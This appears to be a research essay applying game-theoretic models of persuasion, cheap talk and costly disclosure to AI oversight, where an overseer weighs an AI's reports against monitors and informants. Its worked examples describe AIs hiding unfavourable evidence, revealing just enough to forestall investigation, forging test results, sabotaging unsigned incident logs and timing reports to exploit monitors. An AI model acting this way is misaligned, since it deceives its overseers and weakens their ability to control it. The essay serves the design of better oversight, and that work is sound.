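For AI systems, proof is likely to be one-sided, since an informant can sometimes prove danger but the AI can seldom prove safety. An informant that always caught unsafe AIs would still reveal whether the AI was safe, because its silence would mean that it was. But the overseer would have to infer this herself. If she ignored silence, her estimate would stay at 0.3 and she would shut down every AI. So when one side lacks proof, the overseer still has to reason strategically, even if the informants have opposed interests.

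### What an informant's silence means

A real informant misses things. Suppose the AI reveals nothing, and the informant finds and shows proof in a share p of unsafe cases. It never accuses a safe AI. If the informant is silent, the overseer's probability of "unsafe" is

q = 0.3(1 − p) / (0.3(1 − p) + 0.7).

She leaves the AI on if this is at most 0.2, which requires p to be at least 5/12, or about 0.42.

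| Share of unsafe AIs caught (p) | Probability of "unsafe" after silence | Decision after silence | AI runs and is unsafe | Worth to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | shut down | 0% | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.20 | leave on | 17.5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | leave on | 15% | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | leave on | 6% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0 | leave on | 0% | 0.70 |

If the probability of detection is below 0.42, the informant is worth nothing to this overseer, because she shuts the AI down whatever she hears. Above 0.42, each additional 10 percentage points is worth 0.12 to her.

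She also needs to know p. If she believes that the informant catches half of unsafe AIs but it catches only a fifth, she leaves the AI on when the informant is silent and gets an average payoff of −0.26. An informant is also silent when it is switched off, so a monitor that catches 80% of unsafe AIs while running, but runs only half the time, has an effective p of 0.4. If she cannot tell when it was running, its silence is not quite enough to justify leaving the AI on.

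Incentives are perverse at the threshold, where p is exactly 5/12. The AI then runs in 87.5% of cases, the most it could achieve by committing to a rule of its own, so an AI that reveals nothing would welcome an informant that catches 42% of unsafe AIs. An informant that wants only shutdown would prefer to seem incompetent, because the overseer shuts down every AI if she thinks the informant is incompetent.

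### Who carries the burden of proof?

Both parties may sometimes have proof. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Shin finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Shin attributes the advantage to the arbitrator's ability to allocate the burden of proof in an adversarial procedure. When neither party proves its case, the arbitrator can rule against the one that should have been able to prove it.

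A simple version of the shutdown example, much cruder than Shin's model, illustrates this. A neutral investigator finds proof of the true state half the time. If it finds nothing, the overseer stays at 0.3 and shuts the AI down. In a second case, the AI and the informant replace the investigator. The AI can sometimes prove that it is safe, and the informant can sometimes prove that the AI is unsafe.

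| Source of evidence | Probability of "unsafe" if nobody shows proof | Decision if nobody shows proof | Worth to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral investigator, 50% | 0.30 | shut down | 0.35 |
| AI 50%, informant 50% | 0.30 | shut down | 0.35 |
| AI 20%, informant 80% | 0.10 | leave on | 0.46 |
| AI 80%, informant 20% | 0.63 | shut down | 0.56 |

The two advocates' success rates average 50% in each case, but they do better than the investigator when one is much better informed than the other. If the informant usually finds proof of danger, its silence is reassuring, and if a safe AI can usually prove its safety, an AI that offers no proof is suspect. An earlier version, Shin (1996), attributes the advantage to increasing returns: each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. The equal case in the table is a tie, whereas Shin's model always favours the adversarial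 procedure. This may be partly because the advocates in Shin's model have more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe them as getting two independent draws of a signal, while the investigator gets one.

Adding an informant does not necessarily make the AI disclose more. Kartik and colleagues show that, when messages are free, each sender discloses exactly what it would disclose alone. They assume that the senders' evidence is independent given the state and that each sender's payoff is linear in the receiver's belief. A sender that makes a better impression with its own evidence then leaves a better final impression whatever the other sender shows, so its best choice does not change. The overseer therefore gains only the informant's own evidence, whereas under committed rules the informant also pushed the AI to admit more.

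### When nobody can check the claims

So far neither party has been able to lie. With cheap talk, the AI can always say "safe" and the informant can always say "unsafe". The overseer then hears the same two claims whatever the facts are, so the overseer's estimate stays at 0.3 and the overseer shuts the AI down.

More elaborate messages do not help the decision-maker, even if the AI and the informant both know whether the AI is safe. Suppose she hears the message that a safe AI sends together with the message that the informant sends when the AI is unsafe. An unsafe AI could produce this pair by pretending to be safe. In equilibrium it must not gain by doing so, so the AI must run no more often after this pair than an unsafe AI already does. When the AI is safe, the informant could produce the same pair by pretending that it is unsafe. The informant must not gain either, so the AI must run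 no less often after this pair than a safe AI already does. An unsafe AI therefore runs at least as often as a safe one, and the messages are worth nothing to the decision-maker.

This argument assumes that the AI always wants to run and the informant always wants shutdown. Milder biases leave more room for communication. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two biased experts one after the other. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both is always better than consulting one, although she does not learn everything. She can learn the rest through a longer debate that allows rebuttal. If both are biased in the same direction, hearing the second expert never helps.

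Suppose the overseer must decide how many hours, from 0 to 10, the AI may work between inspections. The AI always wants 2 hours more than is best for her, and the informant wants 2 hours fewer, so neither wants an unlimited error in its own favour. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi show that when two experts both know the right answer and report at the same time, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the distance between the most extreme states. Here the biases add up to 4 hours and half the distance is 5, so such an equilibrium exists.

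The overseer has to respond to conflicting reports in a way that makes lying unattractive to both the AI and the informant. If the AI reports 6 hours and the informant reports 5, she could allow only 1. If the right number was 5, the AI has lost by exaggerating. If it was 6, the informant, which wanted 4, ends up further from 4 than if it had told the truth. The difficulty is that, after hearing 5 and 6, she must believe the right number is 1. Battaglini, whose work Ambrus and Takahashi extend, also warned that equilibria that depend on such beliefs are less plausible.

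*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that full revelation is also possible when a decision has several dimensions and the decision-maker consults more than one expert. This holds for almost all combinations of biases, however large the conflict. The decision-maker asks each expert only about matters on which that expert's interests coincide with the decision-maker's.

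Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. The policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education, and gives the remainder to healthcare.

Battaglini's construction assumes that the state can be any point in an unlimited space. With a fixed budget, the two analysts' figures can add up to more than the total, and the policymaker needs a response that discourages both from exaggerating. Here she can threaten to give the whole budget to healthcare, the outcome both analysts like least. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when biases are very large, full revelation depends on whether such a shared worst outcome exists. For instance, if the possible states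 form a disc and the biases point in different directions, full revelation is possible only when neither bias is larger than the disc's radius.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the idea in the laboratory with two yes-or-no facts. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one. The amount depended partly on whether each sender shared the receiver's interest in one of the facts.

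None of this helps if the overseer is choosing only between running and shutdown, because neither informant shares her interests on any part of that question. She would have to widen the decision to include other matters, such as which files the AI can read. An AI that wants to keep running but does not care about file access might advise her honestly on that, as long as its answer did not affect whether it stayed on.

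### Informants paid for shutdowns

A developer could create an opposed informant by rewarding a monitor for every shutdown it causes. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a model by Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) that supports a similar arrangement. In this model, gathering information takes effort that the employer cannot see, and pay depends only on the employer's decision. Two advocates with opposed interests then either produce more information than one unbiased agent or cost the employer less. But if the overseer cannot check the monitor's alarms, they are cheap talk, and a monitor rewarded for shutdowns does best by raising an alarm every time.

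Even occasional false alarms make an informant considerably less useful. If an informant catches 80% of unsafe AIs but also accuses a share f of safe ones, following its advice is worth 0.46 − 0.7f to the overseer. This value is 0.32 at a false-alarm rate of 20% and falls to 0 at about 66%, where so few safe AIs escape accusation that the informant's silence no longer justifies leaving an AI running.

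The developer can instead tie rewards to evidence that investigators later confirm. Suppose the informant receives R for each confirmed alarm and pays a fine F for each unconfirmed one. If it thinks that the AI is unsafe with probability b, and investigators always discover the truth, it gains from raising an alarm when

bR − (1 − b)F > 0, or equivalently b > F/(R + F).

Setting R to four times F makes the informant's threshold 0.2, the same as the overseer's. The ratio matches the overseer's own losses, which are 4 for running an unsafe AI and 1 for shutting down a safe one.

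If investigators confirm only half of the true alarms, the informant's threshold rises to 0.4, and it will stay silent about some AIs that the developer would want to shut down. Raising the reward to nine times the fine brings the threshold back to 0.2. To set the reward, the developer therefore has to know how often investigations succeed, which is hard to learn when the AI is already off. Investigators can examine what the AI did and wrote, but they cannot observe the harm it would have caused later. An informant paid on confirmed evidence will therefore look mainly for past misconduct that left a record and have little reason to report an AI that has behaved well so far.

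## When does adding an informant leave the overseer knowing less?

The AI cannot make the overseer unlearn what an informant reveals, but the informant changes what the AI gains by revealing things itself. Sometimes the AI responds by revealing less, and the overseer loses more information than the informant adds.

### Informants that can report only on themselves

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug works for a given consumer with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half of all consumers always buy whichever drug is more likely to work. The other half buy that drug only if its chance of working is above 0.5. Each company either reveals nothing or lets every consumer find out whether its own drug would work for them. The table gives the share of consumers who buy from each company, with company A's share first.

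| | B reveals nothing | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| A reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

A sells more by revealing nothing, whatever B does. If A alone reveals, 80% of consumers learn that A's drug would not work well for them, and those of them who always buy something buy from B. The same is true for B, so consumers learn nothing, although both companies would sell more if both revealed.

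With the same numbers, a single company would have informed its customers, so they lose this information when a competitor arrives. If A were the only seller, half of consumers would buy its drug regardless. By revealing, A would also win the selective consumers for whom the drug works, raising its share from 0.5 to 0.6.

The same example can be applied to two AIs instead of drugs. Each AI has a 0.2 probability of being sound, meaning free of a dangerous fault, and can reveal only its own condition. The overseer gives routine work, which is half of the total, to whichever AI is more likely to be sound. She gives sensitive work only to an AI that is more likely sound than not. If each AI wants as much work as possible, the payoffs are the same as in the table, and the overseer learns nothing about either AI, although she would have learned whether a single AI was faulty.

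This failure requires AIs that are probably faulty. In the running example, each AI has a 0.7 probability of being safe, so the overseer would trust even a silent AI with sensitive work. If its rival stays silent, an AI gets 70% of the work by revealing its condition and 50% by staying silent. If its rival reveals, it gets about 48% by revealing and 30% by staying silent. Both AIs would therefore reveal everything. With this division of work, silence by both AIs is an equilibrium only if each has at most a 25% chance of being safe.

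More competitors may also help. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, Au and Kawai (2020) study senders who compete for a receiver's choice by disclosing information about their own proposals. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, and approaches full disclosure as that number goes to infinity.

An investigation can also reveal how good the investigator is. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two news organisations, each of which has good reporters with probability 1/4. Each organisation can immediately publish what is already public, or investigate first. Good reporters finish an investigation sooner, so consumers can judge reporters by the delay. Consumers later buy from whichever organisation they think is better. If only one organisation investigates, they choose it only when its reporters turn out to be good, which happens a quarter of the time.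 Both organisations therefore publish immediately unless they care enough about accuracy for its own sake.

Companies that compete to sell AI monitors could have a similar reason to prefer quick scans. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider an embargo, which stops anyone from publishing before the slowest investigation could finish. This removes the penalty for being thorough, but an organisation that does not care about accuracy still has no reason to investigate.

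### Facts split between informants

In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two facts together determine the state. Every sender would like the public to know both facts, but would rather it knew neither than only one. The public learns both if each sender can reveal both. But if each can reveal only one, there is an equilibrium in which everyone stays silent, because a sender who spoke alone would leave the public knowing only one fact.

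Suppose an auditor sees only the logs that a developer passes on, which show that the AI switched off a safety check. Only the AI's own records show that the check was about to delete users' data. The auditor and the AI may both want the overseer to understand the incident but think that half the story would mislead her. Each then stays silent because it expects the other to stay silent.

The drug companies would each keep quiet even if they expected the other to speak. The auditor and the AI would both speak if either could rely on the other, so talking before they report could solve the problem. An auditor with both sets of records would not need to talk to anyone first. An overseer who replaces that auditor with two specialists, each with half the records, may therefore go from knowing everything to knowing nothing.

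A milder problem can arise when each informant can produce only a limited amount of evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine a food company that uses genetically modified ingredients and a rival that does not. Doubts about safety hurt the first company a lot and help the rival a little. If research were unlimited, the first company would settle the question alone. When each company's research is limited, the first does as much as it can and the rival does none, although their joint profits would be highest if both did as much as they could.

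If an overseer splits a fixed number of safety tests equally between an AI and an informant that benefits from doubt, she could waste half of them. She might learn more by letting the AI use them all, provided the tests are standard and the AI must publish every result.

### Independent tests, replies and random choices

Adding a sender can reduce the information revealed even when every sender can investigate everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that more competition tends to bring out more information when senders can run any test they like. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, identify three assumptions behind the claim that adding senders cannot reduce information: senders can correlate their tests in any way, they reveal information at the same time, and they do not randomise over their choice of test. Li and Norman give examples in which adding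 a sender reduces information when any one of these assumptions fails.

The first and third assumptions matter because they let a sender choose which of the overseer's beliefs its evidence affects. If an informant's test sometimes leaves the overseer with a belief the AI dislikes, the AI can add evidence in only those cases. If the two tests err independently, or the informant chooses its test at random, the AI's evidence also affects beliefs it would rather leave alone, so it may prefer to add nothing.

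Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, give a numerical example of what goes wrong when one sender can reply to another. In a simplified version, an overseer initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to an AI being safe. She lets it run freely if this probability is at least 2/3, restricts it if the probability is between 1/2 and 2/3, and shuts it down if the probability is below 1/2. Her only informant is an auditor that earns fees from supervising restricted systems. The auditor values restrictions at 1, free running at 0.5 and shutdown at 0.

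Under the auditor's best rule, the overseer is certain that the AI is safe in 60% of cases and thinks the probability that it is safe is exactly 1/2 in the other 40%. She restricts the AI in that 40%, and the auditor gets 0.7 on average.

Now the overseer lets the AI, which values only running freely, respond with tests of its own. Whenever the auditor's report leaves her probability at 1/2, the AI runs a test that raises it to 2/3 three-quarters of the time and lowers it to 0 otherwise. She then either lets the AI run freely or shuts it down, so no supervisor is needed. The auditor's payoff from its old rule falls to 0.45. Because it can get 0.5 by revealing nothing, it does so, and the overseer lets every AI run freely. In Li and Norman's version, with a prior of 0.8, the receiver becomes certain of the state in 60% of cases with one sender and at most 40% with two.

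The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the tests are correlated, because separate AI systems will usually make partly independent errors. Ravindran and Cui showed that fully opposed senders still reveal everything when their tests are independent. The risk that adding an informant leaves the overseer knowing less is therefore greater when the informant, like this auditor, agrees with the AI about some outcomes.

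*Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies independent tests without assuming that the senders have opposed interests. If the receiver has a single best action in each state and the senders have enough distinct messages, there is an equilibrium in which she always learns the best action. It need not be the only equilibrium, and a numerical search in the paper found *local* equilibria that the senders prefer. In a local equilibrium, no sender gains from a small change of rule. Hossain and colleagues also prove that even working out one sender's best reply to another is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A designer may therefore be unable to calculate in advance how a new informant will affect the AI's disclosures.

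### When disclosing or concealing is costly

When messages are free and the senders' evidence is independent, adding an informant does not change what the AI discloses, at least if the AI's payoff is linear in the overseer's belief. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that an added informant makes the other senders, including the AI, disclose less when disclosure is costly and more when concealment is costly. Disclosure may take computing time or legal review, or give away methods a company wants to protect. Concealment may be costly because somebody may later discover and punish it.

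The explanation rests on a theorem about beliefs that Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove in *Information Validates the Prior*. Suppose Anne and Bob disagree about how likely an AI is to be unsafe but agree on how reliable a test is. Each expects the test, on average, to bring the other's view closer to their own, and expects a more informative test to bring it closer still.

For example, suppose Anne's probability of "unsafe" is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.3. They are about to see the result of the strict test, which flags every unsafe AI and half of the safe ones. Bob's probability will be about 0.46 after a flag and 0 after a clean result. Anne puts the chance of a flag at 55%, so she expects Bob's probability to average about 0.25. She would expect an average of about 0.19 if the test flagged only a fifth of safe AIs, and 0.10 if it made no errors. Bob expects his own probability to average 0.3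 whichever test they use.

An AI with private evidence is in Anne's position, and an overseer who hears nothing from it is in Bob's. Suppose again that the overseer allots computing time in proportion to her confidence that the AI is safe. The AI's evidence puts the probability of "unsafe" at 0.1, but if the AI stays silent, she will assume 0.3, so disclosure gains it 0.2. If an informant is about to run the strict test, the AI expects her estimate after its silence to average only 0.25, so disclosure gains it about 0.15. If disclosure also has a downside worth 0.18 to the AI, it discloses when it is the only source and stays silent when there is an informant.

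Suppose concealment carries a penalty of 0.18, and the AI has bad evidence that would put the overseer's probability at 0.5 if disclosed. Silence again leaves her at 0.3, so hiding the evidence lowers her estimate by 0.2. That is more than the penalty, so the AI hides the evidence when it is the only source. If an informant will run the strict test, the AI expects her to end up at about 0.35 if it stays silent. Hiding the evidence then lowers her estimate by only 0.15, which is less than the penalty, so the AI discloses.

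| | Gain without informant | Gain with informant | Effect of a cost of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing good evidence | 0.20 | 0.15 | informant stops disclosure |
| Hiding bad evidence | 0.20 | 0.15 | informant stops concealment |

These figures hold fixed how the overseer interprets silence. In equilibrium her interpretation also adjusts, but Kartik and colleagues prove that neither effect changes direction. With a concealment cost, she always gains from another sender. With a disclosure cost, she gets evidence from the new sender but less from the old one, and she can end up knowing less overall.

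In one example, two states are equally likely, and senders have evidence that is sometimes conclusive and sometimes only suggestive. The cost of disclosure is 0.36. A lone sender discloses either kind of evidence when it is favourable. When a sender with opposed interests joins, each discloses only conclusive evidence. The receiver's average squared error is 0.25 with no information, 0.1864 with one sender and 0.19 with two. An overseer who went to the trouble of finding an opposed informant would therefore end up slightly worse informed. Raising the cost to 0.38 allows an equilibrium in which the receiver does as well as with one sender, so lowering the cost of disclosure can also leave the receiver worse informed.

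The theorem applies to forged evidence too. In their earlier paper, Kartik and colleagues consider a sender who can falsify information at a cost and a receiver who also has an outside source. The sender expects this source to undo part of any false impression, so it has less reason to falsify when the outside information is better. An informant could therefore discourage an AI from forging test results without identifying a forgery.

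Shared evidence is a problem even if disclosure is free. Suppose an AI and an opposed informant may each have seen the same log. If neither mentions it, the AI may have hidden a log that reflected badly on it, or the informant may have hidden one that reflected well on the AI and that the AI had not seen. The second possibility makes the AI's silence look less bad. Kartik and colleagues prove that each sender here discloses strictly less than it would alone, and that some decision-makers would do better to hear only one of them. A monitor that reads only the transcripts the AI can also quote from may have this effect.

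### When investigating is costly

With costs, it is also no longer an equilibrium for the AI and an opposed informant to both reveal everything, because once one does, the other can save its costs by revealing nothing. *When many speak, less is said*, a master's thesis by Thieme (2025), adds such costs to the example of the prosecutor and the defence attorney. Thieme numerically found an approximate equilibrium in which both attorneys randomise and together reveal less than the prosecutor would alone. The result is for one moderate level of costs, so it shows only that adding an informant can reduce what is revealed.

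An informant with exactly the overseer's goals can also fall short. In the running example, suppose such an informant sees the AI's report and can then give up 0.4 in payoff to learn the state with certainty. If the report leaves the probability of "unsafe" at q ≤ 0.2, the overseer will run the AI. An investigation would save her a loss of 4 with probability q, so it is worthwhile only if 4q > 0.4, or q > 0.1.

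The AI therefore hides just enough to keep q at 0.1. It reports "fine" whenever it is safe and in about 26% of unsafe cases. The informant never investigates, and the AI is unsafe but still running in 7.8% of all cases. This compares with 17.5% without an informant and 0 if investigation were free.

| Cost of investigating | Probability of "unsafe" after "fine" | AI runs and is unsafe | Worth to the overseer |
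|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.7% | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 7.8% | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 12.4% | 0.21 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.20 | 17.5% | 0 |

At a cost of 0.4, the overseer gets the same 0.39 that she could have had by announcing a stricter threshold of 0.1, which she would have been tempted to abandon. The informant's threat to investigate, however, is credible because investigating is worthwhile when q is a little above 0.1. But someone who judged the informant by its record would see that it had never investigated anything and might cut its budget, which would return the overseer to 0.

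The AI's reports also prevent an investigation that would otherwise take place. If the AI said nothing, q would stay at 0.3. Knowing the state would then be worth 0.7, so the informant would investigate at a cost of 0.4 and the overseer would always learn the truth. The AI's partly honest reports make the overseer just confident enough that the informant doesn't investigate. If she bears the cost of investigations, she still prefers this outcome, because 0.39 is more than 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, but if somebody else bears it, the AI's reports leave her worse off.

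Adding more informants of this kind can leave the overseer knowing less. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when information takes effort to gather, senders who all want more of it face a public goods problem. Suppose that the AI is silent and two informants share the overseer's aims. Each would investigate if it were alone, but each prefers that the other do it. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each investigates with probability 3/7, so nobody investigates in about 33% of cases. With ten informants, that rises to about 54%. In other equilibria, one informant investigates and the others rely on it, but identical copies of a monitor may have no way to settle which one investigates. The overseer can solve this problem by assigning the job to one of them.

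Opposed interests may help when informants have to search for evidence, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates whose pay depends only on the decision. Suppose there may be evidence for expanding an AI's permissions and evidence for cutting them, and that finding both would leave the permissions unchanged. An investigator who earns a bonus for any change has no reason to keep looking after finding evidence on one side, because finding evidence on the other would lose them the bonus. An advocate whose pay rises as the decision moves its way always gains from finding evidence for its own side, so two opposing advocates will search both sides between them if the pay is high enough.

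This conclusion is compatible with Thieme's because the models differ. Dewatripont and Tirole compare two advocates with a neutral agent, and the employer pays for the search. Thieme compares two advocates with one, and each advocate bears its own costs. How well the case for advocates applies to AI monitors depends on how much the developer can observe. A developer can measure how many tests a monitor ran and how much computing time it used, and could reward those directly. It is harder to tell whether a capable model chose tests that were likely to find anything.

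### What designers can change

Designers can let each informant report on more things. In the drug example, either company would reveal the quality of the other's drug, and once the rules allow this, full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Two AIs that compete for work should likewise be able to test each other. An auditor needs access to every record relevant to an incident and should also be able to gather evidence the AI has not seen.

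Each report should also reliably identify its author. In *Babel*, Kwiek (2025) studies receivers who cannot tell which sender a message came from, and finds that some senders may then benefit from sabotaging the shared message. If an AI and its monitor can write to the same unsigned incident log, the AI could sabotage the log by filling it with false alarms.

If the AIs can report only on themselves, the overseer can change how much they lose by reporting. In the example with two AIs, she could promise to split routine work equally whatever they reveal. An AI that reveals would then get 0.35 of the work if its rival stays silent and 0.34 if its rival also reveals, compared with 0.25 for staying silent, so both would reveal. However, a faulty AI would sometimes do routine work that a sound one could have done. The decision rules that Teja and colleagues construct avoid such a loss in their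 model.

Costs are often the easiest thing to change. Lowering the cost of an investigation from 0.4 to 0.2 in the running example raises the overseer's payoff from 0.39 to 0.55, even though the informant investigates in neither case. In the example with the strict test, a subsidy of 0.04 would reduce the AI's disclosure cost from 0.18 to 0.14, and the AI would disclose again despite the informant. A penalty for concealment has the added advantage that informants make it more effective. But it works only if someone can later establish what the AI knew and did not report, so the developer has to keep records that the AI cannot edit.

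## Does it matter who speaks first and who speaks last?

An AI that writes its own reports can often choose whether to report before the informant has said anything or wait and respond to what the informant finds. Speaking last sometimes helps the AI a great deal, as in the previous section, where the auditor kept quiet because the AI could reply. But the AI gains nothing by choosing the order when the informant is fully opposed to it.

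### Working backwards from the last speaker

Suppose the AI reports first. The informant then sees the result and can add tests before the overseer decides. As before, tests are free, both parties can run any test, and q is the probability the overseer assigns to "unsafe".

The informant's best response depends only on q, the unsafe share among AIs that give the same report. If q is above 0.2, the overseer will shut the AI down and the informant adds nothing. If q is lower, the informant proves some of the AIs that gave that report safe until the unsafe share among the rest rises just past 0.2. When q is 0.1, for example, it has to prove slightly more than half of them safe, and the overseer shuts down the others. In general, the AI can expect to run in a fraction 1 − 5q of the cases it reports as "fine".

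| q after a "fine" report | Cases reported "fine" | Share of these that run | AI runs overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 77.8% | 50% | 38.9% |
| 0.05 | 73.7% | 75% | 55.3% |
| 0 | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The rule that was best for the AI on its own is now the worst in the table. The AI does best by admitting to every unsafe case.

If the AI speaks last and the informant has left q above 0.2, the AI admits to just enough unsafe cases to bring the rest down to 0.2, and it runs in a fraction (1 − q)/0.8 of cases. It runs in 87.5% of cases if the informant says nothing, 70% if the informant reveals everything, and more than 70% if the informant's disclosure leaves any doubt. The informant therefore reveals everything, and the overseer gets 0.7 in either order.

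In *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, Wu (2018) solves the prosecutor and defence attorney example the same way. Wu also proves that full disclosure is an equilibrium whenever two senders with zero-sum payoffs speak in turn.

Li and Norman give a test for full disclosure that doesn't depend on the order in which the senders speak. Every equilibrium is fully revealing if, at each borderline belief, where the overseer is indifferent between two actions, some sender would strictly prefer full disclosure. In the running example, the only borderline belief is 0.2, and one sender would strictly prefer full disclosure there whichever action the overseer takes. If she would leave the AI on, the informant gets 0 but would average 0.2 under full disclosure. If she would shut it down, the AI gets 0 but would average 0.8.

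### Withholding good news to avoid a reply

When interests are only partly opposed, a sender may withhold something it wants the overseer to know, because disclosing it would provoke a further disclosure that the sender dislikes. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, give an example with two senders and five levels of disclosure. The receiver learns the highest level that either sender discloses.

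Suppose disclosure ranges from level 1, a bare summary of an AI's conduct, to level 5, its complete records. From best to worst, the AI ranks the levels 2, 4, 1, 5, 3, and the informant ranks them 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. Alone, the AI would disclose level 2. If the informant speaks after it, disclosing level 2 would lead the informant to disclose level 3, which the AI likes least, so the AI discloses only level 1.

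| Who reports | Level the overseer reaches |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 |
| Informant alone | 1 |
| AI, then informant | 1 |
| Informant, then AI | 2 |
| Both at once | 5 |

The last row assumes that the senders repeatedly rule out any choice that is never better than another and sometimes worse, until no such choices remain. Hu and Sobel show that this process leads to the equilibrium the senders like best, provided they are never indifferent between levels. Reporting simultaneously therefore does not always lead to full disclosure. It does here because at every level below 5, the AI or the informant would gain by disclosing more.

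The overseer can also do better by promising when she will stop asking. If she hears the AI first and promises not to consult the informant once the AI has disclosed level 4, the AI discloses level 4. She can even reach level 5 by asking the AI, then the informant, then the AI again, with a promise to stop if the informant discloses level 3. If the AI first disclosed anything below level 4, the process would end at level 3, so the AI prefers to disclose everything. Hu and Sobel prove that some such procedure always matches the outcome of simultaneous reporting, and that none exceeds it. The promise may be hard to keep, because if the informant did stop at level 3, the overseer could get to level 4 by breaking it and asking the AI again.

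### What changes when the order is reversed

The example of the auditor shows how large the effect of order can be. As before, the overseer starts with a probability of 0.8 that the AI is safe, lets it run freely at 2/3 or above, restricts it between 1/2 and 2/3, and shuts it down below 1/2. The AI still values only running freely. The auditor now gets 0.5 for any AI that runs freely, 2 for restricting an unsafe AI, and nothing otherwise. (If every restriction paid 1, as in the earlier version, the auditor's best rule on its own would keep her just below 2/3 and not at 1/2, so the fee here depends on whether the restriction was needed.)

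Suppose the AI has to speak first. If it leaves the overseer with a probability between 1/2 and 1 that it is safe, the auditor will prove some of these AIs safe and leave the rest at exactly 1/2, where the overseer restricts them. The AI would then run freely in 60% of cases if it said nothing, compared with 80% if it revealed everything. It has this reason to reveal everything because the auditor can't promise to stay silent when the AI is probably safe.

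| Who reports | What the overseer learns | Unsafe AIs running freely, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | nothing | 20% |
| Auditor alone | certain in 60% of cases | 0% |
| Auditor, then AI | nothing that changes her decision | 20% |
| AI, then auditor | everything | 0% |
| Both at once | everything | 0% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern comes from an example by Li and Norman with four possible actions. In their example, too, one speaking order leads to full disclosure, while the other can leave the receiver with less information than a single sender would have given her.

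When the AI speaks first here, the auditor never reports anything. Wu proves that games of this kind always have a "silent" equilibrium, in which at most one sender reveals information, and Li and Norman found the same result independently. A sender can reveal in advance whatever later senders would have revealed in response, which leaves them with nothing to add. As with the informant that never had to investigate, the auditor's presence makes the AI disclose, so an overseer who dismissed the auditor for never reporting anything would go from learning everything to learning nothing.

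### Sealed reports, first speakers and rebuttals

Li and Norman prove that, for typical payoffs, senders who report simultaneously never reveal less than senders who report in turn. With two states, simultaneous senders always reveal at least as much. Taking turns can leave more ambiguity because a sender who would like to disclose more may hold back for fear of how a later sender will respond.

An overseer can make the reports simultaneous by collecting them sealed, but the AI would rather see the other report first. Li and Norman point out that, with two states, the last speaker prefers sequential reports to simultaneous ones. In the auditor example, speaking last lets the AI run freely in every case instead of in 80% of cases. A developer gives an AI this advantage by letting it read its monitor's findings before it files its own report.

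The theorem requires that the senders can match each other's random errors and do not randomise over their choice of test. If either condition fails, taking turns can reveal more than sealed reports. Separate AI systems will seldom meet the first condition, so sealed reports are still a sensible default, but the theorem does not guarantee that they reveal as much as taking turns.

If informants must report in turn, Li and Norman prove that adding one who speaks before everyone else never makes the outcome less informative. The later speakers determine which beliefs will survive, and a new first speaker can only narrow that set. There is no such guarantee for an informant added later. But adding a first speaker may not help, either. The overseer learned everything when an auditor spoke after the AI, but nothing when the auditor spoke before it.

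Extra rounds of rebuttal add little in this model. Because a sender can reveal any amount in one turn, only each sender's last turn affects which beliefs survive. The order AI, informant, auditor, informant therefore leaves the same set of beliefs as AI, auditor, informant.

The exception is the opening turn, which can matter when there are more than two states. One of Li and Norman's examples can be applied to an AI that is equally likely to be safe, faulty or deceptive. The AI wants the overseer to be unable to tell safe from faulty, and the informant wants her to be unable to tell faulty from deceptive. Both prefer either outcome to full disclosure, so whoever speaks first determines which two states she can't tell apart.

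Li and Norman suggest that courts and debates allow repeated rebuttals because people can follow only so much in a single argument, or because the parties know different things. Both reasons apply to a human overseeing a capable AI. In Krishna and Morgan's model, experts whose claims nobody can check also reveal more when they can rebut each other.

### A laboratory test

These results assume that the first speaker foresees the reply and that the second speaker makes it. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested this with 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls. The receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could choose a perfect detector, a noisy one that wrongly showed "red" for a fifth of blue balls,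 or no detector.

There were 14 sessions of 30 paid rounds each. In half of them, a second sender earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's detector and its report, then chose from similar options with the noise favouring blue. In theory, a lone sender always uses the noisy detector, and a first sender with an opponent always uses the perfect one.

| | One sender | Two senders |
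|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses possible with the evidence shown | 87.9% | 95.6% |
| Correct guesses made | 86% | 93% |
| First sender chose the perfect detector | 25% | 34% |
| First sender chose the noisy detector | 66% | 48% |
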